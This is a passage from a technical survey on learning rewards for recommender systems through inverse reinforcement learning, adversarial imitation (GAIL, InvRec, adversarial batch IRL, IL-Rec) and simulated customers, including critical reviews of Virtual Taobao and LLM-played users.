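These users were all simulated and shared one reward function. Li and colleagues list the shared reward function as a limitation, and it is a serious one for a recommender, which personalises because users' tastes differ. They also ran a version with neural networks. When the true reward in that version was a random function, the gains were smaller and some systems got worse after the first cycle.

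The results also showed that as ISO improved a loosely constrained system over repeated cycles, users' trajectories became more alike, because most now passed through the same few rewarding states. The logs then held less evidence about other states, and the reward estimates got worse from one cycle to the next.

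## Reward from telling expert behaviour apart from imitation

Most early IRL methods had to solve a complete RL problem for every small change to the reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoids this when the goal is only to imitate an expert. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator, which learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and uses the discriminator's output as the policy's reward. The expert can be a user, as in *An Adversarial Imitation Click Model for Information Retrieval* (2021), which applies GAIL to clicks on search results. But the recommendation methods described below all use another recommender as the expert, which makes them system-centric.

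### Occupancy measures

GAIL compares policies by their *occupancy measures*. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Suppose a recommender shows two pages per session with one video on each, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The first video is about cooking 80% of the time and football 20% of the time. After a cooking video, the second is equally likely to be about either subject. After a football video, the second is always about cooking.

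| State | Video shown | Probability in that state | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page | Cooking | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| First page | Football | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Second page, after cooking | Cooking | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Second page, after cooking | Football | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Second page, after football | Cooking | 1.0 | 0.18 |

The third row, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5. The policy's value is the sum of each occupancy times the reward for its row, so two policies with the same occupancy measure do equally well under any reward. The occupancies also determine the policy. Dividing 0.36 by 0.72, the total for its state, gives the action's probability, 0.5.

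Matching Abbeel and Ng's feature totals constrains an apprentice less than matching the whole occupancy measure, which requires it to behave exactly as the expert does. For example, this recommender's total for cooking is 1.34, and an apprentice could match that total by always opening with cooking and showing it less often on the second page.

### From matching to a discriminator

Ho and Ermon start from maximum causal entropy IRL, but they let the reward be any function of state and action. With that much freedom a reward can fit the accidents of a small log, so they add a penalty $\psi(r)$ on the reward function:

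$$\min_r \max_\pi \; \psi(r) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)] + H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r(s,a)]$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $H$ is the causal entropy, and the expectations are discounted totals over a session. The adversarial user model has an objective of the same form, but it treats each page separately.

Ho and Ermon proved that finding this reward and then running RL on it produces the same policy as solving

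$$\min_\pi \; d_\psi(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi_E}) - H(\pi)$$

where $d_\psi$ is a measure of how far apart the two occupancy measures are, and depends on the penalty $\psi$. The proof swaps the order of the minimum and the maximum, a step that *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a recent paper on imitation among several agents, also uses in restating the result. Anyone who only wants the policy can therefore look for it directly.

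Without a penalty, the imitator has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. This is a bad idea in practice, because any real log covers a tiny fraction of the possible states and actions, and exact matching would rule out everything else. Abbeel and Ng's weighted sums of features avoid the problem, but only work if somebody chooses the features well. Ho and Ermon designed a penalty that permits any reward that is positive everywhere, and that becomes large if the expert's own actions earn very little. The distance then becomes

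$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

which is the objective of the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the expert, rather than the imitator, produced the pair $(s,a)$. Ho and Ermon themselves use $D$ for the opposite probability, and several recommender papers follow them. The formulas below keep to the first convention, so a high $D$ always means "looks like the expert".

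As in any generative adversarial network, the best discriminator is a ratio of frequencies, here $D = \rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_{\pi_E} + \rho_\pi)$, with both occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives $D_{JS} - \log 4$, where $D_{JS}$ is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

$$D_{JS} = D_{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m) + D_{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_\pi + \rho_{\pi_E})$$

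The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over draws from $p$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two occupancy measures are identical and $\log 4$, about 1.39, when they do not overlap. Training the imitator against the discriminator therefore reduces a distance between the imitator's behaviour and the expert's.

In each training iteration, the algorithm runs the imitator in its environment and adjusts $D$ to separate the resulting pairs from the expert's. It then improves the imitator by one step of RL, using $-\log(1 - D)$ as the reward. A pair with $D = 0.75$ gets a reward of 1.39, and one with $D = 0.25$ gets 0.29. To keep noisy estimates from making the policy much worse, Ho and Ermon use *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one.

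The RL step credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so the imitator learns to stay in states that the expert would be in. *Behavioural cloning*, a simpler method, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. One wrong prediction can take the policy to a state that the expert never visited, where it has no expert action to copy, and its errors accumulate.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts they had trained on the true rewards. On the hardest task, moving a humanoid body, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one easier task. GAIL makes good use of demonstrations, but it needed roughly as many trials in the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts. Failed trials do little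 harm in a simulation, but a recommender's failed trials give real people bad recommendations, so researchers usually run them on simulated customers.

### Why the reward disappears

GAIL's reward depends on the imitator as well as the expert. Suppose each session has one page, and the expert shows cooking 75% of the time and football 25%. These are the best discriminator's outputs, and the resulting rewards, for three different imitators:

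| Imitator's share of cooking | $D$, cooking | $D$, football | Reward, cooking | Reward, football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Cooking earns more than football if the imitator shows too little of it, and less if the imitator shows too much. When the imitation is perfect, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere and the two earn the same. The expert is identical in all three rows, so the reward cannot describe the expert's goal and only indicates which way the imitator should move next. A new recommender trained on the final discriminator would earn 0.69 for every recommendation.

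This does not matter to someone who wants a policy, as Ho and Ermon did. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the expert was aiming at. *Adversarial IRL*, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, deals with the problem by restricting the form of the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The imitator's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ is already known, so training the discriminator means learning $f$. With perfect imitation, $D$ is still 1/2, but this now requires $\exp f$ to equal $\pi$, which equals the expert's policy $\pi_E$. So $f$ equals $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ and still ranks the actions. In the example, $f$ is −0.29 for cooking and −1.39 for football. Fitting the logit model to choices in the same proportions would give the same gap of 1.10, or $\log 3$. The imitator's reward in this method is $\log D - \log(1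 - D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi$, the learned function plus an entropy bonus.

In longer sessions, $f$ also includes the value of whatever an action leads to. In the earlier example of the funny clip and the baking course, $f$ would be −1.40 for the clip and −0.28 for the course, although the clip had the higher immediate reward. The full version of adversarial IRL therefore also gives the discriminator the next state $s'$ and splits $f$ into $g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. Here $h$ is meant to capture the value of the pages, leaving $g$ as the reward, but this works only under further assumptions about the environment and the form of $g$.

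### InvRec

Chen and colleagues built InvRec on GAIL's unrestricted discriminator and published it at the CIKM conference in November 2021. They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who developed the adversarial user model.

InvRec has an *actor* network, which turns a user's recent items and demographic details into a recommendation policy, a *critic* network, which predicts the reward to come, and a discriminator. The algorithm begins by sampling states and actions from the expert. Each round of training then has four steps:

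1. Run the current recommender and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator to separate these from the expert's.
3. Estimate the *advantage* of each recommendation, meaning how far the rewards that followed it exceeded the critic's prediction.
4. Make recommendations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The third step uses *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which combines the critic's errors on this page and later ones, giving later errors less weight. The fourth uses *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which is related to TRPO but needs less computation, and removes the incentive for large changes to the policy. InvRec sets the threshold at 20%, so if the old policy showed a kettle with probability 0.10 and the kettle did better than predicted, raising the probability above 0.12 does not improve PPO's objective any further.

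Chen and colleagues ran the test in Virtual Taobao, a simulated shop with customers modelled on real logs. They had trained the expert recommender there for 200,000 sessions with a standard RL algorithm, *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), using the reward that the simulator supplies for customers' responses. The demonstrations therefore reflect human behaviour only to the extent that the simulated customers resemble real ones.

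InvRec's best CTR was 0.643 ± 0.061 (95% confidence interval). CTR here means the reward collected in a session divided by the maximum possible, which is ten per page. Chen and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for GAE and PPO, and the CTR ranged only from 0.626 to 0.643, so the choice of settings made no detectable difference.

Chen and colleagues' plots also show InvRec outperforming four earlier methods, but three of those methods were at a disadvantage. One relies on a knowledge graph, which Virtual Taobao does not provide. The other two, including the adversarial user model, were designed for a different purpose, and Chen and colleagues kept only their network structure.

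A more basic difficulty is that InvRec's reward combines the simulator's own reward with a bonus from the discriminator. IRL is meant to work without a given reward, but InvRec had one throughout, and its expert had learned from the same one. Training the recommender on each part alone would show what the discriminator contributed, but the published ablation compares optimisation algorithms instead. The CTR of 0.643 shows that a recommender with access to simulated feedback and a trained expert can do well in the simulator, but it provides almost no evidence that the method can infer what users want.

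Chen and colleagues nearly concede this in a later manuscript, describing their reward as "distant from the reward function which used to reflect user's preference". The manuscript adds tests in two smaller simulators, RecSim and RecoGym, where InvRec did about as well as the other methods. Chen and colleagues attribute the similar results to the small size of the simulators, one of which has only 100 users and 10 items.

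The discriminator bonus also has a sign problem. InvRec's formulas follow Ho and Ermon's convention, in which the discriminator's output is the probability that the imitator produced a pair, or $1 - D$ in the notation used here. The printed bonus is the logarithm of this output, $\log(1 - D)$. It is −0.11 for a recommendation with a 10% chance of coming from the expert and −2.30 for one with a 90% chance, so a recommender that maximised it would avoid behaving like the expert. Ho and Ermon train the imitator to minimise this quantity. The later manuscript replaces the bonus with a difference of two logarithms, but the sign still conflicts with the printed loss.

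This may be only a misprint, and the program that produced the results may well have used the right sign. We cannot tell from the results, because the simulator's own reward could have produced a good CTR even if the bonus had the wrong sign.

### InvRec's successor

In *Generative Adversarial Reward Learning for Generalized Behavior Tendency Inference* (2021), Chen, Yao and colleagues extended their method to traffic lights and eye movements, making four main changes.

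One concerns the distance between the expert and the imitator. If the two never do the same thing in the same state, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum however similar their actions are. An imitator that shows pasta recipes where the expert shows bread recipes is then as far away as one that shows football, and small improvements earn nothing. The *Wasserstein distance* takes similarity into account. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) defines it, for imitation learning, as the largest gap in average score that any permitted scoring function can find between the two policies:

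$$W(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi_E}) = \sup_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(s,a)]$$

The function $f$ must never change faster than its inputs do, so pasta and bread must have similar scores. Researchers call the network that learns $f$ a Wasserstein critic. It differs from InvRec's critic, which predicts future reward.

A *gradient penalty* enforces the limit on how fast the discriminator's output can change with its input. It adds $(\|\nabla D\| - 1)^2$ to the loss, where $\|\nabla D\|$ is that rate of change. However, the final loss that Chen and colleagues print still contains the logarithms from GAIL, so it looks more like GAIL with a gradient penalty than a Wasserstein method.

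InvRec used fresh sessions in each round and then discarded them. Its successor stores past recommendations in a *replay buffer* and trains the discriminator on them, so it needs fewer new sessions. Older versions of the recommender produced much of the stored data, so the loss weights each pair by its frequency under the current policy relative to its frequency in the buffer.

The last change deals with *absorbing states*, states that a session cannot leave, such as the one after the user closes the app. GAIL's reward $-\log(1 - D)$ is always positive, so a longer session gets a higher total reward almost regardless of what happens in it. At $D = 1/2$, the total before discounting is 2.08 for three pages and 6.93 for ten. A recommender could therefore increase its reward by keeping people scrolling, even if the expert would have let them leave. The alternative reward $\log D$ is always negative,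 which favours ending the session as soon as possible. The successor uses $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which can be positive or negative, and also learns a reward for the state after the end, so stopping no longer gets zero reward by default. The total still includes the simulator's own reward.

The traffic and recommendation tests again used experts trained in the simulator. Only the eye-movement test used human demonstrations, which were recordings of people searching for objects in photographs. One measure in that test is how directly the gaze travels to its target, with 1 meaning a straight line. People and an earlier IRL method both scored 0.862, while the new method scored 0.881. Chen and colleagues count the higher score as better, though it is a slightly worse imitation of people. The new method did a little better than the earlier one on the mismatch between human and predicted search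 times, at 0.961 against 0.987.

For recommendation, the paper has a table of CTRs for 36 combinations of GAE and PPO settings, the best of which is again 0.643 ± 0.061. All 36 CTRs and their confidence intervals are identical to those in the InvRec paper. The same figures appear in the later InvRec manuscript, which uses a different reward, and in the version of the successor that Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) published under the same title. That version also plots an earlier method, apparently InvRec, as a separate and weaker competitor, which is hard to reconcile with identical tables. Whatever the explanation, the four tables report one set of measurements, so the successor's table is not independent evidence for either method.

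### Learning from a log without a simulator

GAIL needs trials, which is a serious obstacle for a company that has only logs. Liu, Su and colleagues (2023) removed this need in *Adversarial Batch Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by rewriting the objective. "Batch" means the method learns from a fixed log. The expert is the unknown mixture of recommenders that produced the log. Liu and colleagues assume its recommendations were neither perfect nor random.

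They define the reward as $\log(d_{\text{log}}/d_\pi)$, where $d_{\text{log}}$ and $d_\pi$ are the frequencies of a state and action in the log and under the new policy. With the best possible discriminator this equals $\log D - \log(1 - D)$. The policy and the reward come from a single problem:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)] + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[e^{-r(s,a)}\right]$$

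The log supplies the second term. The first is the average reward under the new policy, which would normally require trying that policy on users. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues write the reward as a difference between values on successive pages, $r(s,a) = v(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s',a')]$. The discounted total over a session is then

$$[v_0 - \gamma v_1] + \gamma[v_1 - \gamma v_2] + \gamma^2[v_2 - \gamma v_3] + \dots = v_0$$

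where $v_t$ is the value on page $t$. Everything cancels except the value on the first page. The log contains plenty of first pages, and the new policy only has to say what it would recommend on them.

The paper prints this objective with the opposite sign for $r$, which contradicts its own definition. The recommender still moves towards the logged behaviour because its update uses the same reversed sign, but anyone who interpreted the learned $r$ as a reward would rank behaviour in reverse order.

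A policy that learns only from a log can perform very badly on items that rarely appear in it. Liu and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy to discourage large changes. They tested the method on two shopping logs, one from the 2015 RecSys Challenge and one from Kaggle. In these tests, they measured how often the item a customer clicked or bought was among the top ten recommendations.

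| Method | Clicks, RecSys | Clicks, Kaggle | Purchases, RecSys | Purchases, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 31.8% | 17.8% | 41.4% | 33.8% |
| Ordinary supervised learning | 37.9% | 26.7% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial user model | 42.1% | 32.6% | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Actor-critic with supervised learning | 42.2% | 32.0% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| Adversarial batch IRL | 44.6% | 33.6% | 56.4% | 59.6% |

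The new method came first in every column, but usually by a percentage point or less. It also trained slightly faster, overtaking supervised learning after an average of 9.2 passes through the data, compared with 10.4 for the next fastest method. Liu and colleagues report that without the KL penalty their method did about as well as supervised learning, which suggests that the gain depended at least as much on the penalty as on the learned reward.

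The clicks and purchases come from real customers, which is an advance on Virtual Taobao, but Liu and colleagues test only the recommendations. They never check the reward against anything customers said they wanted, and by definition it measures resemblance to the log. An item the old recommenders promoted heavily would have a high reward until the new policy promoted it equally often.

### A language model as the expert

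Zhang and colleagues also had to learn from imperfect demonstrations. They used an LLM's recommendations as the expert behaviour, and LLMs make things up and tend to favour popular items. Their 2025 method, IL-Rec, therefore weights each demonstrated recommendation by a combination of two estimates of its quality.

One estimate comes from a simulator trained on users' ratings, and increases with the recommendation's advantage over the simulator's expected value for that state. The other is the discriminator's odds that the LLM produced the recommendation, $D/(1 - D)$, raised to an adjustable power. With a power of 1, a recommendation with $D = 0.75$ has a weight of 3. The small policy then learns to copy the demonstrations in proportion to their weights, while an RL step improves its expected reward.

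The discriminator's reward is $-\log(1 - D)$, which has the sign that GAIL requires. Zhang and colleagues call their method adversarial IRL, but their discriminator lacks the special form that preserves a reward after imitation succeeds. As the small policy approaches the LLM, the reward approaches a constant, as it does in GAIL.

The tests used simulated sessions based on video games from Steam and books from Amazon. Ratings ranged from 1 to 5, with hours of play used as ratings for Steam. The main method for comparison was BiLLP, which has an LLM make every recommendation itself.

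| | BiLLP, Steam | IL-Rec, Steam | BiLLP, Amazon | IL-Rec, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward per session | 69.2 | 78.5 | 42.4 | 48.2 |
| Reward per recommendation | 4.50 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.33 |
| Recommendations per session | 15.4 | 17.5 | 9.4 | 11.1 |

IL-Rec's small policy earned about 13% more total reward on both datasets than the kind of LLM system it learned from. On Steam, removing the discriminator's weight, which is based on resemblance to the LLM, reduced the total to 71.4. Removing the simulator's weight, which is based on ratings, reduced it to 63.4, and removing both reduced it to 67.4. So weighting the demonstrations only by resemblance to the LLM was worse than not weighting them, but adding that weight to the ratings-based one helped.

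The choice of LLM made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the main results, and replacing it with GPT-4 raised the total from 78.5 to 128.3 on Steam and from 48.2 to 64.1 on Amazon. Both models are now years out of date, so a current LLM might well do better.

With GPT-3.5, IL-Rec's whole gain over BiLLP came from longer sessions, since its average recommendation earned slightly less reward. The longer sessions don't show that users were more satisfied, because the simulated users did not decide when to leave. A Steam session ended when four of the last 50 recommendations belonged to the same category, or after 100 recommendations. Amazon sessions followed a similar rule. IL-Rec's sessions were longer because it varied the categories more, which real users may or may not want.

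## Simulated customers learned from logs

A *simulated customer* is a model trained on logs to respond to recommendations as real users did. Zhang and colleagues used a hand-written rule to end IL-Rec's simulated sessions, but other researchers use logs to learn when people leave, as well as what they click and buy.

A model can reproduce behaviour without recovering the reason for it. Suppose 20% of viewers who reach page three close the app because the page bores them, and another 10% because their bus has arrived. A simulated customer that leaves 30% of the time matches the exit rate in the log. If the platform improves page three until it bores nobody, exits will fall to 10%, but the model can predict this only if some of the pages in its log were equally good.

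### Virtual Taobao

*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the simulated shop that InvRec later used. It was built to improve product search on Taobao, one of the largest online retail platforms. The paper models shopping as two linked decision processes. The search engine receives a customer's features and request, and its action is a list of numbers that determines how products are ranked. Its reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The customer sees the engine's action and the page number, then buys, turns the page or leaves. The paper describes the customer's reward function as "currently unknown to us".

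The simulator first needs customers. An ordinary generative adversarial network tended to produce only the commonest kinds, so Shi and colleagues developed *GAN-SD* (GAN for Simulating Distributions), whose generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[D(G(z))] + \alpha H(V) - \beta D_{KL}(V \,\|\, V_{\text{real}})$$

$G(z)$ is a generated customer, $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of how likely the customer is to be real, and $V$ is the mix of customer types that the generator produces. The entropy term rewards variety, and the KL term penalises a mix that differs from the real one. Shi and colleagues set both weights to 1.

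Suppose real customers fall into three types, in proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. A generator that produces only the most common type scores −0.51 on the last two terms together, while one that matches the real mix scores 0.90. A mix of about 47%, 33% and 19% scores highest, at 0.99, because the entropy term rewards variety even when the real customers are less varied. The discriminator has to correct this, and it seems to have done so. Shi and colleagues generated a million customers, and their plots show proportions close to the real ones for search category, purchasing power and a marker of high-level customers.

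The simulated customers also need a policy for choosing their actions. GAIL trains one policy in a fixed environment, but a customer's environment is the search engine, which Taobao wanted to change. Shi and colleagues therefore used *multi-agent adversarial imitation learning* (MAIL) to train imitations of the customers and the engine together. Each round works as in GAIL, except that customers generated by GAN-SD interact with an imitation engine, and the discriminator's output serves as the reward for both policies. The simulator keeps the customer policy, and any search engine under test replaces the imitation engine.

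The customer's "reward" in MAIL measures only how realistic the interaction looks. A realistic exit gets the same reward as a realistic purchase, whether or not the customer was pleased. This was enough for Shi and colleagues to simulate a shop, but it means Virtual Taobao does not estimate what its customers want.

### Keeping the search engine from exploiting errors

Shi and colleagues found that a powerful RL algorithm could do well in the simulator but badly in the real shop. The simulator was most accurate for search policies similar to the one that produced its data, but a policy that stays close to that one cannot improve on it much.

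Their compromise was the *action norm constraint* (ANC), which reduces the engine's reward for unusually large actions:

$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1 + \rho \max\{\|a\| - \mu,\, 0\}}$$

Here $\|a\|$ is the length of the action vector. With their settings, $\rho = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, a purchase gives a reward of 1 if the vector's length is at most 0.01, and 0.5 if it is 1.01. They chose length because most recorded actions were small. In live tests on Taobao, a policy trained with the constraint sold more goods, with a higher total value, than one trained without it.

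An action's length is a rough measure of how unusual it is. The public version of Virtual Taobao scores each product by multiplying its attributes by the numbers in the engine's action and adding the results, so doubling every number leaves the ranking unchanged. But the simulated customer in Shi and colleagues' design responds to the numbers themselves, so doubling them might make it buy more from an identical page. The constraint would discourage this exploit, but not a small action that points in an unusual direction.

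### Results in the real shop

Shi and colleagues collected about 400 million records by running a random engine policy on part of Taobao's live traffic. The policy presumably reduced sales somewhat, but the records show how customers respond to many different pages, which ordinary logs rarely do.

The main measure was the share of displayed pages on which a customer bought something. On the real Taobao, the policy trained in the simulator scored 0.101. Two supervised methods trained directly on the records scored 0.096 and 0.098. One learned to copy the engine actions that had preceded purchases, and the other also learned to avoid actions that had not. The improvement of 3% to 5% was measured on real purchases, so it is better evidence than almost any of the simulated results described so far. But both supervised methods were simple, and Shi and colleagues don't report margins of error or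 a comparison with Taobao's regular search ranking.

They also tested whether the policies would remain useful as customers changed. They trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's data, then tested it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over a random policy shrank with time. With simulators built by behavioural cloning, the advantage shrank faster, and after a month the policy did worse than random. However, the later customers were simulated too, and the description suggests that each policy was tested on customers simulated by the same method as those it was trained on. The result shows that MAIL's simulators remained more consistent with one another than the cloned ones did, but it doesn't directly show how well they predict real customers' behaviour a month later.

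Researchers outside Alibaba use a public version of the simulator, which has further limits. In a student project, *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2020) point out that it has no concrete products. A recommender receives a description of a customer and returns 27 numbers that nobody can match to actual products. Yu, Gu and colleagues also say that the recommender's actions do not affect the customer's next round. This may be slightly too strong, since each customer has three attributes that change during a session, but three numbers can represent few lasting effects. Researchers usually justify RL by its ability to plan for such effects, so the public version is a poor test of RL.

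### Training and testing on imitations

IRecGAN, the method in *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (2019), trains a user model, a recommender and a discriminator together. The user model is fitted to a log and generates simulated sessions for the recommender to learn from. The discriminator estimates how realistic each session looks, and the method scales down the rewards in less realistic ones. For example, a simulated purchase might count for 0.9 in a session that looks realistic and 0.2 in one that doesn't.

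Like the action norm constraint, this limits how much a recommender can gain from the user model's errors, and it has a similar drawback. An excellent recommendation that no earlier system made will also differ from the log, so the discriminator may discount it.

Neither test involved live users. The one the researchers called online used an artificial environment with 10 states and 50 items, and the other reranked items in an old shopping log. One NeurIPS reviewer (2019) found it unclear how promising the method would be as a deployed recommender. Another noted that the results lacked statistical significance figures.

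Many papers use "online" in this loose sense. *Plug-and-Play Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Policy Synthesis for Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in the public Virtual Taobao as online evaluation. Its recommenders learned from Virtual Taobao's simulated customers, in some cases with help from an expert also trained there, and were then tested on those same customers. InvRec's CTR of 0.643 also comes from Virtual Taobao, and some of MTRec's results come from a simulator too.

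Training and testing a recommender in the same simulator is circular. A simulated customer might buy saucepans too readily because the log contained only a few saucepan pages, which happened to do well. A recommender that learns this will show saucepans constantly and score highly in the simulator. A stronger algorithm may find more errors of this kind, so its score can go up while its value to real customers goes down. Testing on newly generated customers does not help if the same model generates them. When algorithms are compared, the winner may just be the one that best exploits the simulator's errors.

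### Simulators as a cheap first screen

Defenders of simulation reply that a simulator is useful even if its scores are inaccurate, as long as it rules out most of the weak candidates before a live experiment. Łajewska (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, gives the usual reasons for screening candidates first. An A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of real users, needs engineering work, plenty of traffic and typically weeks of data.

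The best evidence for this comes from YouTube Music, which asks new users to pick artists they like. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, trained simulated users on logs of this process. One network generates a user's favourite artists, using what earlier users listened to most after joining. Another determines whether the user selects each artist and whether they continue. Hsu and colleagues connected the simulated users to the production system and tried a new policy that favoured artists people were likely to select.

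| Test | Users | Change in selections | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | About 134,000 real | −0.76% | −5.05% to 3.04% |
| Simulation | 200,000 simulated | +1.36% | −0.11% to 2.83% |
| After launch | 500,000 real | +1.17% | −0.03% to 2.36% |

The simulation came much closer to the launch result than the live experiment did. Its interval was also narrower, which Hsu and colleagues count as an advantage, but that interval measures only the randomness of simulated choices. Simulating ten million users would make it very narrow without adding any information about real people.

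In another test they simulated nine settings of a policy that balances popular artists against variety. They then tested the two most promising settings live, along with a third that had looked neutral in simulation. The simulation ranked the three in the same order as a large live experiment, while only one of three smaller live experiments matched that order. This is limited evidence for the simulation, because the top two settings differed by 0.04 percentage points in the large experiment, far less than its margin of error, and a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

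Hsu and colleagues expect such a simulator to help when its training data are varied and the new policy is not radically different from the old ones. The random policy gave Virtual Taobao varied training data, and the action norm constraint was meant to keep the new policy from departing radically from the old ones.

A simulator for AliExpress, Alibaba's international shop, shows what can go wrong. In *Imitate The World*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the simulated customers with GAIL and compared four ranking models in the simulator and on live traffic. They also computed NDCG on fixed lists of simulated responses. The last two columns give each model's difference from the point-wise model, with the live figures averaged over ten days.

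| Ranking model | NDCG | Simulator | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | 0.623 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair-wise | 0.621 | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| ListMLE | 0.627 | −1.0% | −2.7% |
| DLCM | 0.634 | −17.1% | −1.6% |

The simulator correctly ranked the point-wise model above DLCM, which anyone choosing by NDCG would have launched. But it exaggerated DLCM's weakness about tenfold and wrongly ranked DLCM below ListMLE. Gao and colleagues recommend treating the simulator's score as a "rough judgment", which seems fair.

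### Users played by language models

Many recent simulators give an LLM a description of a person and instruct it to act as that person would. The LLM has general knowledge of films or shopping that a small model could not learn from one log. It also has tendencies of its own, which several studies from 2026 have measured.

*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested two such simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER. Simulated users saw lists of 20 items, four to a page, and were assigned different activity levels while their tastes stayed the same. On film lists where half the items came from the bottom of the recommender's ranking, Agent4Rec's average satisfaction score was 3.18 for inactive users and 7.44 for active ones. When 90% of the items came from the bottom, active users still gave an average of 6.51. A company that tested its good recommender on inactive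 users and its bad one on active users would therefore choose the bad one.

Real people show the opposite tendency. In the MovieLens data, more active users give lower ratings on average (rank correlation −0.37). To correct the simulation, Kim and colleagues tell the LLM whether each page meets the user's usual standard and make it leave after two poor pages in a row. This reduces the problem, but partly by bringing back a hand-written exit rule.

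LLMs also make simulated customers too keen. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an LLM sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in payment. Chen gave an LLM each conversation up to a certain point and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another LLM rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding. The simulated messages were on average 0.09 steps closer to deciding than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 steps closer for those who did not. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones.

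Even a perfect simulator would show some difference in error between buyers and non-buyers, which Chen treats as the main sign of an unfaithful simulator. This is because it predicts from the conversation so far, without information about who will later buy. If two people have had identical conversations and one now loses interest, that person is less likely to buy. Grouping people by whether they later bought therefore makes accurate predictions look too optimistic about non-buyers and too pessimistic about buyers. Across both groups, however, a perfect simulator's errors would cancel out. Here the errors were positive for both groups, so the simulator does have a general bias towards interest. Telling the LLM that the customer might be uninterested or impatient cut this bias to a fifth of its original size.

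Sales conversations differ from recommendation sessions, but simulated users seem to be too agreeable in general. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people who were using AI agents for set tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than people did, and the agents succeeded more often with simulators. The choice of LLM also affects the results. In *SimRec* (2026), a study of conversational shopping, replacing the LLM behind one simulated user raised one measure of the recommender's performance by 0.78 percentage points and lowered another by 1.66.

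*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) presents ContextSim, a simulator that gives each simulated user a daily schedule, a location and a budget. Its predictions correlated better with the results of 55 past A/B tests on a food platform than those of earlier simulators did. It is less clear how well ContextSim predicts individual tastes. When the real person had watched half of the films in a list, it classified 82% of films correctly. When they had watched only one in ten, its accuracy fell to 71%, although rejecting every film would have scored 90%.

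ContextSim also learns to give reasons. Bougie and colleagues show an LLM what a person did, ask it to explain the choice, and train the simulated user on the explanations. They tested the simulated user on shopping sessions in which real people had recorded their own reasons at each step. GPT-4o rated 84% of ContextSim's steps coherent, against 29% for the best earlier simulator. These ratings measured whether each reason and action suited the shopper's profile and situation, so a high score doesn't show that the reasons were the shopper's own.

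## What a log can and cannot determine about a user's reward

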